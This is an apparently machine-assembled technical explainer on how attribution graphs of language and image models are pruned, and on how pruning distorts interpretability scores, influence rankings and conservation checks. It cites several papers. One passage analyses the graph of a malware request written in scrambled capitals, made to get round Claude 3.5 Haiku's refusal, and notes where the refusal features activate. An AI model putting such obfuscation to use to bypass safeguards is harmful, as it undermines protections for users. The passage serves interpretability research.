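They also varied the threshold to chart how the numbers of nodes and edges trade off against both scores. They report that they can generally reduce the number of nodes tenfold "while reducing completeness by only 20%". The 20% loss of "behavior explained" is therefore a loss of completeness, the more lenient of the two scores. In the seven-node graph, pruning reduces the completeness score by 24% and the replacement score by 40%. Replacement falls further because a single missing node is enough to break a route.

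The same thresholds also remove different proportions of different graphs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, built graphs of whole conversations in which each feature node stands for an entire turn instead of a single token. They applied the 80% and 98% thresholds to a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused, then complied, and finally repeated itself. This reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300 and from 10.4 million edges to about 110,000.

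That is a reduction of less than sixfold in nodes and about 95-fold in edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe tenfold and five-hundredfold reductions as typical. The more the influence is concentrated in a few nodes, the fewer nodes an 80% threshold keeps. The node count at a fixed threshold therefore reflects how concentrated the influence is, but not how much of the output the graph explains.

### Why pruned graphs look simpler

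Ameisen and colleagues measure the complexity of a graph by the average length of its paths from tokens to the output, because a reader has to interpret every link. They add up the strength of all paths with at most one edge, at most two edges, and so on, and divide each sum by the total influence of the tokens, which is the replacement score. In the seven-node graph, all three paths from a token have two edges, so the average is 2.0.

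The researchers compared unpruned CLT graphs with unpruned graphs from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on pretraining prompts and found that the CLT paths were shorter. The average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs come from a single pair of graphs, for the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen. The researchers do not specify whether those two graphs were also unpruned.

A separate pair of graphs shows what the extra length costs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues list these scores:

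| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLT | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The linked graphs are pruned at the default settings, but the scores probably describe the full graphs. Pruning usually reduces completeness by about 20%, so a pruned graph with a score of 0.80 would have scored about 1.0 before pruning, with no error nodes.

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the walk is about equally likely to hit an error node on any step in either graph. The relation between the scores implies that the average walk takes about 2.0 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the PLT graph. A longer walk has more chances to hit an error node before it reaches a token, which explains why the replacement scores are so far apart.

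Long routes are also more vulnerable to deletion. Ameisen and colleagues describe a risk they call "chain-breaking", where one missing feature in a chain of similar features prevents a researcher from tracing the path further back. They mention it as a reason to prefer CLTs, but a pruning rule that removes a link has the same effect.

Every feature along a chain with no branches has the same influence, however far it is from the output. Influence divides where a route branches, so the individual features on a long, branched route have little influence, and pruning removes them first.

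Suppose an output gets half of its input from one feature, which depends entirely on token A. The other half comes from ten equally strong features. Each of these draws equally on ten earlier features of its own, and all hundred earlier features depend entirely on token B.

| Nodes | Number | Influence of each | Combined influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The feature that depends on A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
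| Token B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later features on the route from B | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Earlier features on the route from B | 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The total influence is 2.5, and an 80% threshold removes the hundred earlier features, leaving 13 of the original 113 nodes, not counting the output. The only complete path starts at token A and has two edges. Token B remains but no longer connects to anything, and the ten later features have no visible inputs.

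In the full graph, half of the influence comes from B through a longer, more distributed route. The average path length in this example falls from 2.5 to 2.0 after pruning, so a reader might conclude that the model relied on a short computation from A. If deleted nodes count as error, the replacement score falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the completeness score from 1.0 to 0.75, but both stay at 1.0 when the pruned graph is scored alone.

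This makes measurements of a pruned graph's shape hard to interpret. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which looks for signs of reasoning errors in pruned graphs, uses the length of the shortest path from any token to any output as one of its measures. Deleting nodes or edges can reduce the average path length, as in the example, but the shortest path can only stay the same, get longer or disappear. The paper also suggests that a highly fragmented graph may indicate a failed computation, but pruning alone can fragment a graph, as the disconnected tokens in both invented examples show.

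### The request in scrambled capitals

Raising the threshold brings back deleted features, but it cannot add anything that was missing from the full graph. In the graph of the scrambled malware request, which asked for an office macro that would search for passwords, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so no threshold can repair the graph. The features related to Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal were active only later, on the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply.

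Restoring every node would add more of the weak features on the scrambled tokens to the graph, but those error nodes would still have no incoming edges and would supply the same share of the influence. Deleting the error nodes and recalculating the shares would make the refusal look better explained without revealing anything new about its cause. Hanna and colleagues warn more generally that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the flow starts at error nodes.

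Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by the number of error nodes, because the prompt looks very different from typical text and the CLT probably reconstructs the model's activations poorly on it. Even on ordinary text, their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. More accurate transcoders would help. On unpruned graphs from the 18-layer model, switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores the most, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

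Researchers can at least use low scores to identify such prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues do. But the scores do not show when the missing step lies in the attention patterns. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, and correctly answered "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

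In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that appear to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They suspect that the features affect the answer by directing the model's attention to that option. Error nodes represent only what the transcoder missed in the MLPs, so leaving out this attention step lowers neither score.

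## Testing the influence ranking by switching features off

The completeness and replacement scores come from the graph itself, so they can't show whether influence identifies the features that matter in the original model. Influence describes the local replacement model, which can diverge from the original as soon as a feature changes. Researchers test the ranking by switching features off in the original model and comparing the size of the resulting change with each feature's influence.

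### The effect on the output

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's output with and without it. They then correlated the divergence with three properties of the feature: its influence on the output nodes, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its activation. Influence correlated most strongly, followed by direct edge weight and then activation.

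They used a Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so a feature that shifts the logits twice as much produces about four times the divergence. This relation is a straight line on logarithmic scales, which a Pearson correlation can detect.

A feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers. Switching it off by subtracting its contribution at each layer while the model runs could count the same effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already alter what the MLP at layer 3 computes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a method they call constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers, hold them fixed, and let the model compute the later layers as usual. This blocks any indirect effect inside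 the range, so the result depends on the range chosen. They tried several ranges for the test on outputs.

The experiments also keep attention patterns at their original values, so, like the graph, they miss any effect a feature has by changing attention. For example, the word "National" has very little influence in the acronym graph, perhaps because it acts mainly through attention. If so, ablating its features with attention frozen would also have little effect, which would match the low influence score even if the word mattered a great deal.

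### The effect on other features

In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues checked influence between pairs of features. They again used 20 prompts and ablated every feature in each graph, but this time they recorded how the activations of later features changed. They patched layers i to i + 2, where i is the layer the ablated feature reads from, and describe this range as arbitrary. They divided each change by the later feature's original activation and took the absolute value, because influence has no sign.

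The Spearman correlation between influence and effect averaged 0.72. This measure compares only the pairs' rankings by influence and by effect, and a value of 1 would mean identical rankings. In scatter plots for three prompts, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect. The researchers conclude that influence is "a fairly good proxy for real effects in the model".

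Part of this agreement is nearly automatic. With attention frozen, removing the source also removes the fixed linear contribution that its direct edge measures. Ameisen and colleagues write that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the patched range extends to the target's own layer. The real test is whether changing feature A also affects feature C through feature B. The experiment can't test this for targets inside the three patched layers, because it holds the intermediate MLP outputs fixed.

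Influence can rank sources incorrectly even for direct effects. In the earlier example, inputs of +10 and −9 left the target with a pre-activation of 1 and gave their sources shares of 53% and 47%. Removing the first source lowers the target's activation from 1 to 0, while removing the second raises it from 1 to 10, so the source with the smaller share has nine times the effect.

Indirect effects are harder to predict when they pass through more layers. In a third experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting shifts in their activations. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, particularly in the size of the shifts. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling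 in the local replacement model causes much of the error in size. An early feature that reaches the output through many layers therefore has a less reliable influence score than a late one.

### Tests on other models

*DifFRACT* gives a comparable result for an image-generation model. It ablated pairs of features in the original model for 30 target features and compared the effects with influence. The Spearman correlation was 0.66 when each graph included incoming edges for up to 500 features. Raising that limit to 1,500 increased the correlation to 0.69 and roughly doubled the number of nodes in the pruned graphs.

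The same work includes a control for features with low scores. One target feature responds to reflections in water and mirrors, and its graph has a dominant source in the previous layer. Suppressing this source removed or visibly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two other features in the source's layer, with about 1% of its direct attribution, changed none of the 85 images. This supports the ranking, but the test covers only one target and compares features at opposite ends of the scale.

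Der and colleagues tested direct edges in their graphs of 300 whole conversations. They compared the weights of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph with the observed change in the target's pre-activation, and found "substantial agreement". This supports the edge weights but not the summed influence, and the test leaves out the weak edges that a cutoff is most likely to remove.

Direct edges to the output can be badly misleading on their own. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether a model answers "Yes" when asked if it detects a concept that researchers have added to its activations. Ablating the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" directly did not measurably change the detection rate. Ablating fewer than 200 features with negative direct effects on "Yes" reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, although their direct edges implied that "Yes"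 would become more likely. The experiment did not test influence, but it fits the finding that direct edges predict ablation effects less well than influence does.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, make a more direct comparison on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They edit the model's weights to change one fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then build attribution graphs before and after the edit and look for features that appear or disappear. They test these features by patching them in the unedited model, either to suppress the old answer or to promote the new one. As a baseline, they patch the same number of features chosen by their influence on the answer being suppressed or promoted.

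Friedman and Song patched one feature at a time to suppress the old answer. The features with the highest influence had larger effects than those chosen by the edit, while features chosen by activation did no better than random ones. Friedman and Song pooled these results from eight edits and treat them as descriptive.

They also patched whole groups of features at once on 24 edits, using the top 5%. The table shows the change in the answer's logit relative to the average logit. In the filtered rows, the edit-based method considered only features that had changed by more than a noise threshold, so both groups were smaller.

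| Aim of the patch | Features chosen by the edit | Features chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the new answer | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Promote the new answer, filtered | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppress the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Suppressing the old answer is closer to testing what pruning requires, because it concerns the features behind an output the model produces. On this test, influence did at least as well as a method designed to find features related to the fact. The absolute effect sizes are inflated, because Friedman and Song set features to as much as −8 times their original activation and report each group's result at its most effective setting.

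### What a correlation says about a cutoff

Pruning uses the ranking to decide which features to keep, and a good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that it keeps the right ones. Influences range over several orders of magnitude, so a score can separate strong features from very weak ones and still order features of similar influence almost at random. The cutoff usually falls between features of similar influence.

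The ablation tests of Ameisen and colleagues also remove one feature at a time, whereas pruning removes hundreds from the graph together. If two features can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing either has little effect, but removing both may change the output. Friedman and Song's group experiment shows that the most influential features matter together, but not that the others are unnecessary. Researchers can only test that by running the model on the retained features alone.

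### Inputs that cancel

Because influence is calculated from absolute values, inputs of +5 and −5 to the same target count as 10 units of input in the graph, even though they cancel in the model.

Suppose an output T receives +5 from feature P, −5 from feature Q and +2 from feature S, so its logit is 2. P and Q both depend entirely on an earlier feature U, and S depends entirely on an earlier feature V. U and V each depend on a different token. The absolute values of the inputs to T add up to 12, and P and Q account for 10 of that.

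| Feature switched off | Influence on T | Logit of T afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0.83 | 2 |
| P | 0.42 | −3 |
| Q | 0.42 | 7 |
| S | 0.17 | 0 |
| V | 0.17 | 0 |

U has the highest influence of any feature, but switching it off doesn't change the output because this removes both P and Q, whose contributions cancel. The smallest set of nodes that reaches 80% of the total influence is U, its token, P and Q. The pruned graph would therefore show only the paths that cancel and omit V and S, which supply all of T's net input.

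Ablating P or Q alone has a large effect, so tests on single features would support their high scores. Ablating U would have no effect despite its high influence. Ameisen and colleagues found few such cases among pairs of features on the three prompts they plotted, so complete cancellation may be rare.

The obvious alternatives also have problems. If the algorithm kept the signs and divided by the net input of 2, the shares of P, Q and S would be 2.5, −2.5 and 1. These shares can grow without limit along a path, and the calculation fails when the inputs cancel exactly. Setting negative weights to zero would remove Q from the graph and still give U an influence of 0.71. It would also hide suppressing features, which mattered a great deal in the detection experiment.

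*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines influence as a signed contribution, but the procedure it cites removes the signs before adding up the paths.

Contributions of opposite sign can still cancel inside a single edge, because an edge adds up all the linear routes between two nodes before the algorithm takes its absolute value. *DifFRACT* also merges a feature's nodes across all image positions and adds up their signed contributions, so a feature that promotes the target in one place and suppresses it in another gets a weak edge, and pruning may remove it. The paper reports that this did not appear to be a limiting factor for the targets it studied.

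Using absolute values also doesn't help when other features have suppressed a feature completely. The suppressed feature is inactive, so it has no node in the graph, and neither influence nor ablation can reveal its role. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when features for familiar people suppressed features for being unable to answer a question. They found the inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

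### Concepts split over several features

The score ranks features, but readers usually look for concepts, and a transcoder may represent one concept with several features. Suppose an output receives 40% of its input from one strong feature, 20% from a concept, and 5% from each of eight other features. All of them depend on the same token, so the total influence is 2.0.

If a single feature carries the concept, its influence is 0.20. The token, the strong feature and this feature together account for exactly 80% of the total influence, so the concept stays in the graph. If ten equal features carry the concept, each has an influence of 0.02 and ranks below the eight others. The algorithm then reaches 80% with the token, the strong feature and four of the eight. It prunes all ten of the concept's features, although together they have four times the influence of any one of those four.

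The graph's scores don't reflect the loss. If we count deleted nodes as error, both versions have a replacement score of 0.60 and a completeness score of 0.75, because the same amount of influence remains in each.

The ablation tests don't detect when pruning removes a concept that is split across ten features. Switching off one of the ten removes only a tenth of the concept, so it has a small effect, which matches the feature's small influence. Ten such features would improve the correlation between influence and effect, even though the cutoff based on that influence removes the whole concept. Friedman and Song note that a single feature rarely moves the logit much, and they attribute this to splitting.

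Splitting is common in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs tended to have less general features. A larger CLT leaves less of the computation in error nodes, but it may also split a concept into pieces that are easier to prune.

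The "during" experiment shows splitting across prompts, which does not mean that many pieces are active on the same prompt. In the acronym graph, which covers a single prompt, six features promote D in the first remaining position, but only one promotes A in the next. If the two groups had equal combined influence, each D feature would have, on average, a sixth of the A feature's influence and would be more likely to fall below a cutoff.

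The number of features a concept must be split across before pruning removes it depends on the graph. In the threshold sweep on "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the 28 nodes removed between 0.80 and 0.70 hold about 10% of the total influence. If the total is about 2, they average 0.007 each. The 82 nodes removed between 0.90 and 0.80 average 0.0024, so the default cutoff lies between these values, and a feature with an influence of 0.02 would survive. A concept with a combined influence of 0.20 would have to be split evenly over at least 28 features to disappear, and possibly as many as 82. A weaker concept with a combined influence of 0.02 could disappear when split evenly over three to nine.

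Grouping related features can repair the ranking only if it happens before the cutoff. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* first selects features by cumulative influence and then groups those that remain. Its higher default threshold keeps more of the weak features, but grouping can't recover any that the selection has already removed.

### Pruned graphs as sources of hypotheses

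Ameisen and colleagues use a pruned graph mostly as "a tool for generating hypotheses about specific mechanisms", which they then test with interventions. They do not present the graph itself as proof of a mechanism. For this purpose, the ranking only has to show researchers enough of the right features, and the correlations indicate how likely a proposed mechanism is to pass its test.

For example, the researchers studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball". The graph suggested two parallel routes. One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, and the other ran from the name and promoted basketball. If the routes are parallel, switching off the features at the start of one should change the output without much effect on the other route. The researchers switched off each group in turn and found this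 result.

These checks are lenient. The researchers usually change several features at once, look at the direction of the effect, and report the layer range where it is largest. Setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the prediction, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym graph, reversing the sign of the single feature that promotes A had only a minor effect on the output, and the effect became clear only when they set the feature to −5 times its original value. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse" and acknowledge that the predictions they can draw from the graphs are much finer than those it can test.

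Interventions also reveal false paths better than missing ones. In the cancellation example, a researcher who switched off U would see no change in the output and know to look elsewhere. In the splitting example, every feature left in the pruned graph would have about the effect that the graph predicts, so the researcher would have no reason to look for the ten that pruning removed.

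## Pruning rules in later tools and models

Circuit-tracer, an open-source library by Hanna and colleagues, lets researchers outside Anthropic build attribution graphs and prune them with the two-step algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues. Other groups have changed the pruning rule. *DifFRACT* gives image and text features separate thresholds. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses language model failures on realistic benchmarks, prunes within each layer and then removes whatever no longer connects to the output.

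### Settings in circuit-tracer

The library keeps the ten most likely output tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability, and ranks everything else by its influence on them. If the model gives one token a probability of 96%, the graph has a single output node and less likely tokens do not affect the ranking. If the top ten tokens together cover only 40%, the graph omits the other 60%, and the 80% threshold applies only to influence on those ten.

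Users can also trace back from a function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them, which can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose feature G adds 4 to the logits of both token A and token B, while feature H adds 1 to A's logit and subtracts 1 from B's. G supplies 80% of the absolute input to each token, so it ranks first whether the graph has one output node or both. In a graph of the difference between A and B, G's effects cancel and H accounts for the whole difference. Only this graph explains why the model gave A a higher logit than B. In a joint post by researchers at five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list a related open problem, which is that attribution graphs explain why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave another way.

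Another setting limits how many nodes the library traces back from, which saves memory on long prompts. With 100 active features per token, a 1,000-token prompt has 100,000 features. A table with a row and a column for each feature has ten billion entries, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. A cap of 7,500 features reduces the table to about 56 million entries, or 225 megabytes. At the same density, the cap affects prompts longer than 75 tokens, and a 1,000-token prompt loses at least 92.5% of its features before pruning starts.

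The published example by Hanna and colleagues prunes with a node threshold of 0.8 and an edge threshold of 0.95. In version 0.5.0 of their package, which comes from a fork (a separately maintained copy) of the main repository, the command-line defaults are 0.8 and 0.98, as in the original algorithm. With the lower edge threshold, the edge pass can discard up to 5% of the total edge score instead of 2%. Because the weakest edges are also the most numerous, two graphs of the same prompt can have the same nodes but very different numbers of edges.

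The library prunes the graph before it writes the files that the browser interface displays. Users can hide more nodes with a filter in the interface, but the filter can't restore nodes that the library has already removed. To get those back, users have to return to the unpruned graph, which the library can save separately, and prune it again with a higher threshold.

Neuronpedia offers the same method on a website, with no installation. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs there by June 2025, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). They can change the pruning settings for each graph and upload graphs made with other libraries and models. Early examples include one of GPT-2 Small by Goodfire and one of a four-layer model by EleutherAI. Two graphs on the site may therefore have been pruned differently, so readers need to know the settings for each when comparing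 their sizes.

### Scoring a graph after pruning

The simple way to score a pruned graph is to end the random walk at every deleted node, which guarantees that pruning can't raise the score. Lindsey and colleagues instead add each removed node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token position before taking absolute values. They then compute the replacement score as usual.

The order matters because contributions of opposite sign can cancel when added. In the seven-node graph from earlier sections, pruning removed F2, which contributes +2 to the output, and F3, which contributes −1. If both share a layer and position with the error node R, which contributes +1, the combined error is 2 + (−1) + 1 = 2. F1 then supplies 6 of the 8 units of input to the output, and the replacement score of the pruned graph is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. If the walk ends at F2 and F3 instead, F1 supplies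 6 of 10 units and the score is 0.45. The two methods agree if F2, F3 and R are all at different positions, because nothing cancels.

This procedure can raise the score above that of the full graph. Suppose an output receives +5 from a feature that survives pruning, +5 from a feature that pruning removes, and −5 from an error node in the same place as the removed feature. If both features trace back entirely to tokens, the full graph has a replacement score of 10/15, or 0.67. After pruning, the removed feature's +5 and the error node's −5 cancel, so the surviving feature supplies all the remaining input and the score is 1.0.

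When the contributions are added with their signs, the error node holds exactly the part of the MLP output that the surviving features fail to reproduce, which is what an error node is supposed to represent. But the score no longer indicates how much of the original graph is missing, and it isn't interchangeable with a score that counts each deleted node separately.

### Sparser transcoders or harder pruning

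Researchers can also get a small graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features per token. Lindsey and colleagues compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2. They took transcoders of the same design that differed in how many features were active per token, pruned their graphs at a range of thresholds, and checked which combination gave the best replacement score for a given final size.

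Combining the two approaches gave better results than using either alone. The researchers estimate that the transcoder should start with about five to ten times as many active features as the reader wants in the final graph. For a graph with 20 features per token, the transcoder should have 100 to 200 active features per token. The tenfold reduction that Ameisen and colleagues describe as typical is at the upper end of this range.

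This estimate depends on the replacement score being the right thing to maximise, and another of the group's experiments gives a reason for caution. The group fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

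### Separate thresholds for images and text

*DifFRACT* applies circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into an image over four denoising steps. The model processes 1,024 image patches and 512 text positions in two parallel streams. In its first 19 blocks, each stream has its own MLPs, and the streams exchange information only through shared attention. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders for both streams in 16 of these blocks.

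Each of their graphs explains the pre-activation of one chosen feature at one position and one denoising step. An image has no next token to trace back from, so this target feature replaces the output node. For example, a graph for a cat-eye feature shows what activated that feature, but not how it affected the finished picture.

Graph construction starts from the target and computes incoming edges for at most 1,000 features, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Each round selects the 50 highest-scoring features whose incoming edges are still unknown. A feature's score is the raw size of its edge into a known node multiplied by the strength of that node's paths to the target. A large edge therefore counts for more than a small one, even if both supply the same share of the input to the nodes they enter. The later pruning step uses shares throughout, so it can rank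 features differently.

When the budget runs out, the contributions of the remaining features go to truncation-error nodes, one for each layer, stream and position. The researchers keep these nodes separate from the ordinary error nodes because the remedy depends on which kind of error dominates a graph: a larger search budget for truncation errors, or better transcoders for reconstruction errors.

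After merging nodes that represent the same feature at different positions, the method ranks the nodes in each stream separately. It keeps the most influential image nodes, up to 80% of the image stream's total influence, and does the same for text. It then applies the 98% edge threshold separately to the edges that start in each stream.

The researchers cite the uneven distribution of features as their reason. Image features dominate the deep blocks and text features cluster in the early ones, so a single ranking could remove whole regions of the graph that take part in the computation. The stream at risk also depends on the denoising step. Across 20 image features, text sources accounted for 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last.

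For example, a hypothetical graph might have 20 image features with an influence of 0.09 each and 20 text features with an influence of 0.01 each, for a total influence of 2.0.

| Rule | Image features kept | Text features kept |
|---|---|---|
| One 80% threshold for all | 18 | 0 |
| 80% for each stream | 16 | 16 |

Both rules retain about 80% of the total influence. The separate thresholds keep the text route in the pruned graph but require 32 features instead of 18. A single ranking always finds the smallest set that reaches 80%, so dividing the nodes into groups can never make the pruned graph smaller.

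The rule also keeps most of a stream's influence even when that stream hardly affects the target. If the text features in the example each had an influence of 0.0001, the rule would still keep 16 of them. Text features in a pruned graph are therefore no evidence that the text affected the target, and a reader also has to look at the edge weights.

Each stream has one input node, which represents all its patches or all its text positions. This node usually ranks near the top, so its influence counts toward the 80% threshold. If the text input node holds 40% of the text stream's influence, the features hold the other 60% and need to contribute only 40 percentage points to reach the threshold. Pruning then keeps two thirds of the features' influence, not 80%.

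The pruning pass keeps every error node, but it includes their outgoing edges in the 98% ranking with all other edges, so an error node can lose some of its weaker connections.

Some evidence supports giving this protection to text nodes in an image feature's graph. FLUX.1[schnell] often paints objects in their usual colour even when the prompt specifies another. For example, it draws a red stop sign when the prompt specifies a white one. Across eight such prompts with 30 images each, the unmodified model produced the requested colour 36.2% of the time. Suppressing the image feature for red raised this to 56.2%. Suppressing it together with three text features that the researchers picked from that image feature's graph raised it to 82.1%.

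Choosing the three text features by how often they were active together with the image feature gave 76.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the features from the graph destroyed the object in fewer images, 13.8% compared with 21.7%. The experiment shows that some text nodes in the graph matter, but the researchers did not compare the two pruning rules, so it doesn't show that a single threshold would have removed those nodes.

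### The size of the pruned graphs

*DifFRACT* reports results for 86 target features from its case studies, 51 in the image stream and 35 in the text stream. The table shows median sizes.

| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes before merging positions | 10,356 | 4,092 |
| Nodes after merging | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes after pruning | 310 | 493 |
| Edges after merging | 272,805 | 421,750 |
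| Edges after pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Over all targets, pruning leaves about 2.4 times fewer nodes and 10 times fewer edges, a much smaller reduction than Ameisen and colleagues report. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two models, because pruning starts from a much smaller graph in the image generator. The budget of 1,000 features has already excluded most of the weak features, and merging positions has reduced the rest. Error nodes are also exempt from pruning, which limits how far the node count can fall. There can be one error node of each type per layer and stream, or up to 60 in a graph whose target is in the last block with a transcoder.

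Graphs of text targets start out smaller but end up larger after pruning. According to the researchers, this is because most of the image stream's influence is concentrated in a few features, so the ranking reaches 80% quickly, while influence is spread more evenly across text features.

An even distribution also makes the cutoff less reliable. In the researchers' ablation tests on all 86 targets, the mean Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Pairs of features with similar low or middling influence differed in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. The researchers attribute the order within such groups to noise. In the text stream, an 80% threshold falls within a large group of such features.

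### The conservation check

The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation once the constant terms are set aside. *DifFRACT* uses this as a test of its graphs. With h for the target's pre-activation and b for all the constants, the full graph satisfies

h − b = sum of all edges into the target

Thresholds and pruning remove some of these edges, which opens a gap between the two sides. The researchers report the gap as a proportion of the left side:

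relative error = |sum of remaining edges − (h − b)| / |h − b|

The target feature in the first section had incoming edges of 2, −0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 1.5. Removing the 0.1 edge leaves a sum of 1.4, a relative error of 7%, while removing the −0.6 edge leaves 2.1, an error of 40%.

Pruning raised the average error from 7.9% to 12.4% for image targets and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text targets. The error before pruning arises mainly because the method drops every contribution smaller than 0.001 when it builds the graph.

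The check is easier to pass than these small numbers make it seem, partly because removed edges can cancel each other out. Pruning can also reduce the error if deleting edges happens to offset an existing gap. The researchers observed this on some targets and call it an artifact of the measure. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another image generator they studied, the median error fell from 42.6% to 41.1% after pruning.

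It also covers only the last step of the computation, because the sum includes only edges that enter the target. A graph could lose everything upstream of the target's direct sources and still pass. The completeness score of Ameisen and colleagues would reflect that loss, because it averages over every node with incoming edges.

The sum includes error nodes, so a graph in which they supplied all the input would have a relative error of zero. The researchers therefore also divide h − b among the kinds of source. The table gives the average shares in percent.

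| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1 | 84.1 |
| Input nodes | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Error nodes of both types | 30.1 | 3.5 |
| Lost to minimum weights | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Lost to pruning | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The two groups of graphs lose about the same amount to pruning, but they explain very different amounts. The researchers write that a graph of an image target accounts for roughly half of the quantity it is meant to explain. On the conservation check alone, the two groups would differ by only about three percentage points.

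### A fixed minimum for every edge

The simplest pruning rule is a fixed cutoff that every edge has to reach, such as the minimum weight of 0.001 in *DifFRACT*. The rule doesn't depend on the rest of the graph, so a program can apply it while still computing the edges.

One weakness of a fixed cutoff is that the many small contributions it removes can add up. The minimum weights left a median gap of 3.10 units for image targets, compared with 1.25 for text targets. Each contribution below the cutoff is smaller than 0.001, so it takes thousands of them to produce a gap of 3.10. The researchers link the difference to how the streams spread information. A merged edge combines contributions from about five positions on average in an image graph and about three in a text graph. When an effect is divided over more positions, more of its pieces fall below the cutoff.

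The right cutoff also depends on the scale of the model's activations. At the noisiest denoising step, the target features had a median pre-activation of 2.0 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 21.8 in FLUX.1[dev], which belongs to the same family as the model in the main experiments. With a cutoff of 0.001 for both, the median relative error before pruning was 42.6% in the first model and 20.3% in the second. *DifFRACT* attributes most of the higher errors on both models to the smaller totals against which it measures the gap. Researchers therefore can't assume that an old cutoff will keep the error as low on a new model, whereas a cumulative threshold adjusts to the scale automatically.

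### A share for each pair of layers

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* uses a coarser graph. Each node is the model's whole hidden state at one layer and one token, and each edge measures how much relevance flows from one state to another. A model with 18 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens gives 360 nodes, far fewer than the thousands in a feature graph. However, a node can't show which of the concepts represented at its token mattered.

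The method can cut edges with a global threshold or with a separate, dynamic threshold for each layer, based on how much of the total weight the strongest edges account for. If a program applies both, the global threshold removes weak edges whatever their share of the weight, including edges that the layer's own threshold would keep.

Another small invented graph shows how the rules differ. The output T receives 95 units from feature P and 5 from feature Q. Ten tokens each contribute 0.3 to P, and an eleventh token, W, contributes 8 to Q. P and Q are in the same layer. P has an influence of 0.95, each of the ten tokens has 0.095, and Q and W have 0.05 each.

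| Rule | What remains besides T |
|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 1 for every edge | P, Q and W |
| 80% of the total node influence | P and seven of the ten tokens |
| 80% of the edge weight between each pair of layers | P, three of the ten tokens, and W with its edge to Q |

The fixed cutoff keeps W because its edge is large, although W's only route to the output carries 5% of the output's input. It also removes every edge into P, so the graph traces the minor route back to the prompt but not the major one. The influence rule keeps the ten weak edges into P because together they determine P, and it drops Q and W.

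*SCAN* also sums attribution over all paths before it applies a cumulative cut, so it too can keep sources whose individual edges are weak. Both approaches depend on how the edges combine, so the program must compute the paths through an edge before it can decide whether to keep that edge.

Making a separate cut for each pair of layers keeps at least one edge from every stage of the computation, because edges are compared only with others between the same two layers. A single 80% cut on all the raw edge weights would keep only the edge from P to T, which holds 86% of the weight in the graph. But the separate cuts don't take later edges into account. W's large edge uses up most of the 80% kept between the tokens and the features, leaving room for only three of P's ten sources. The cut between the features and T then removes the edge from Q, because P's edge alone exceeds 80%. As a result,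 W and Q are connected only to each other.

### Removing what no longer connects

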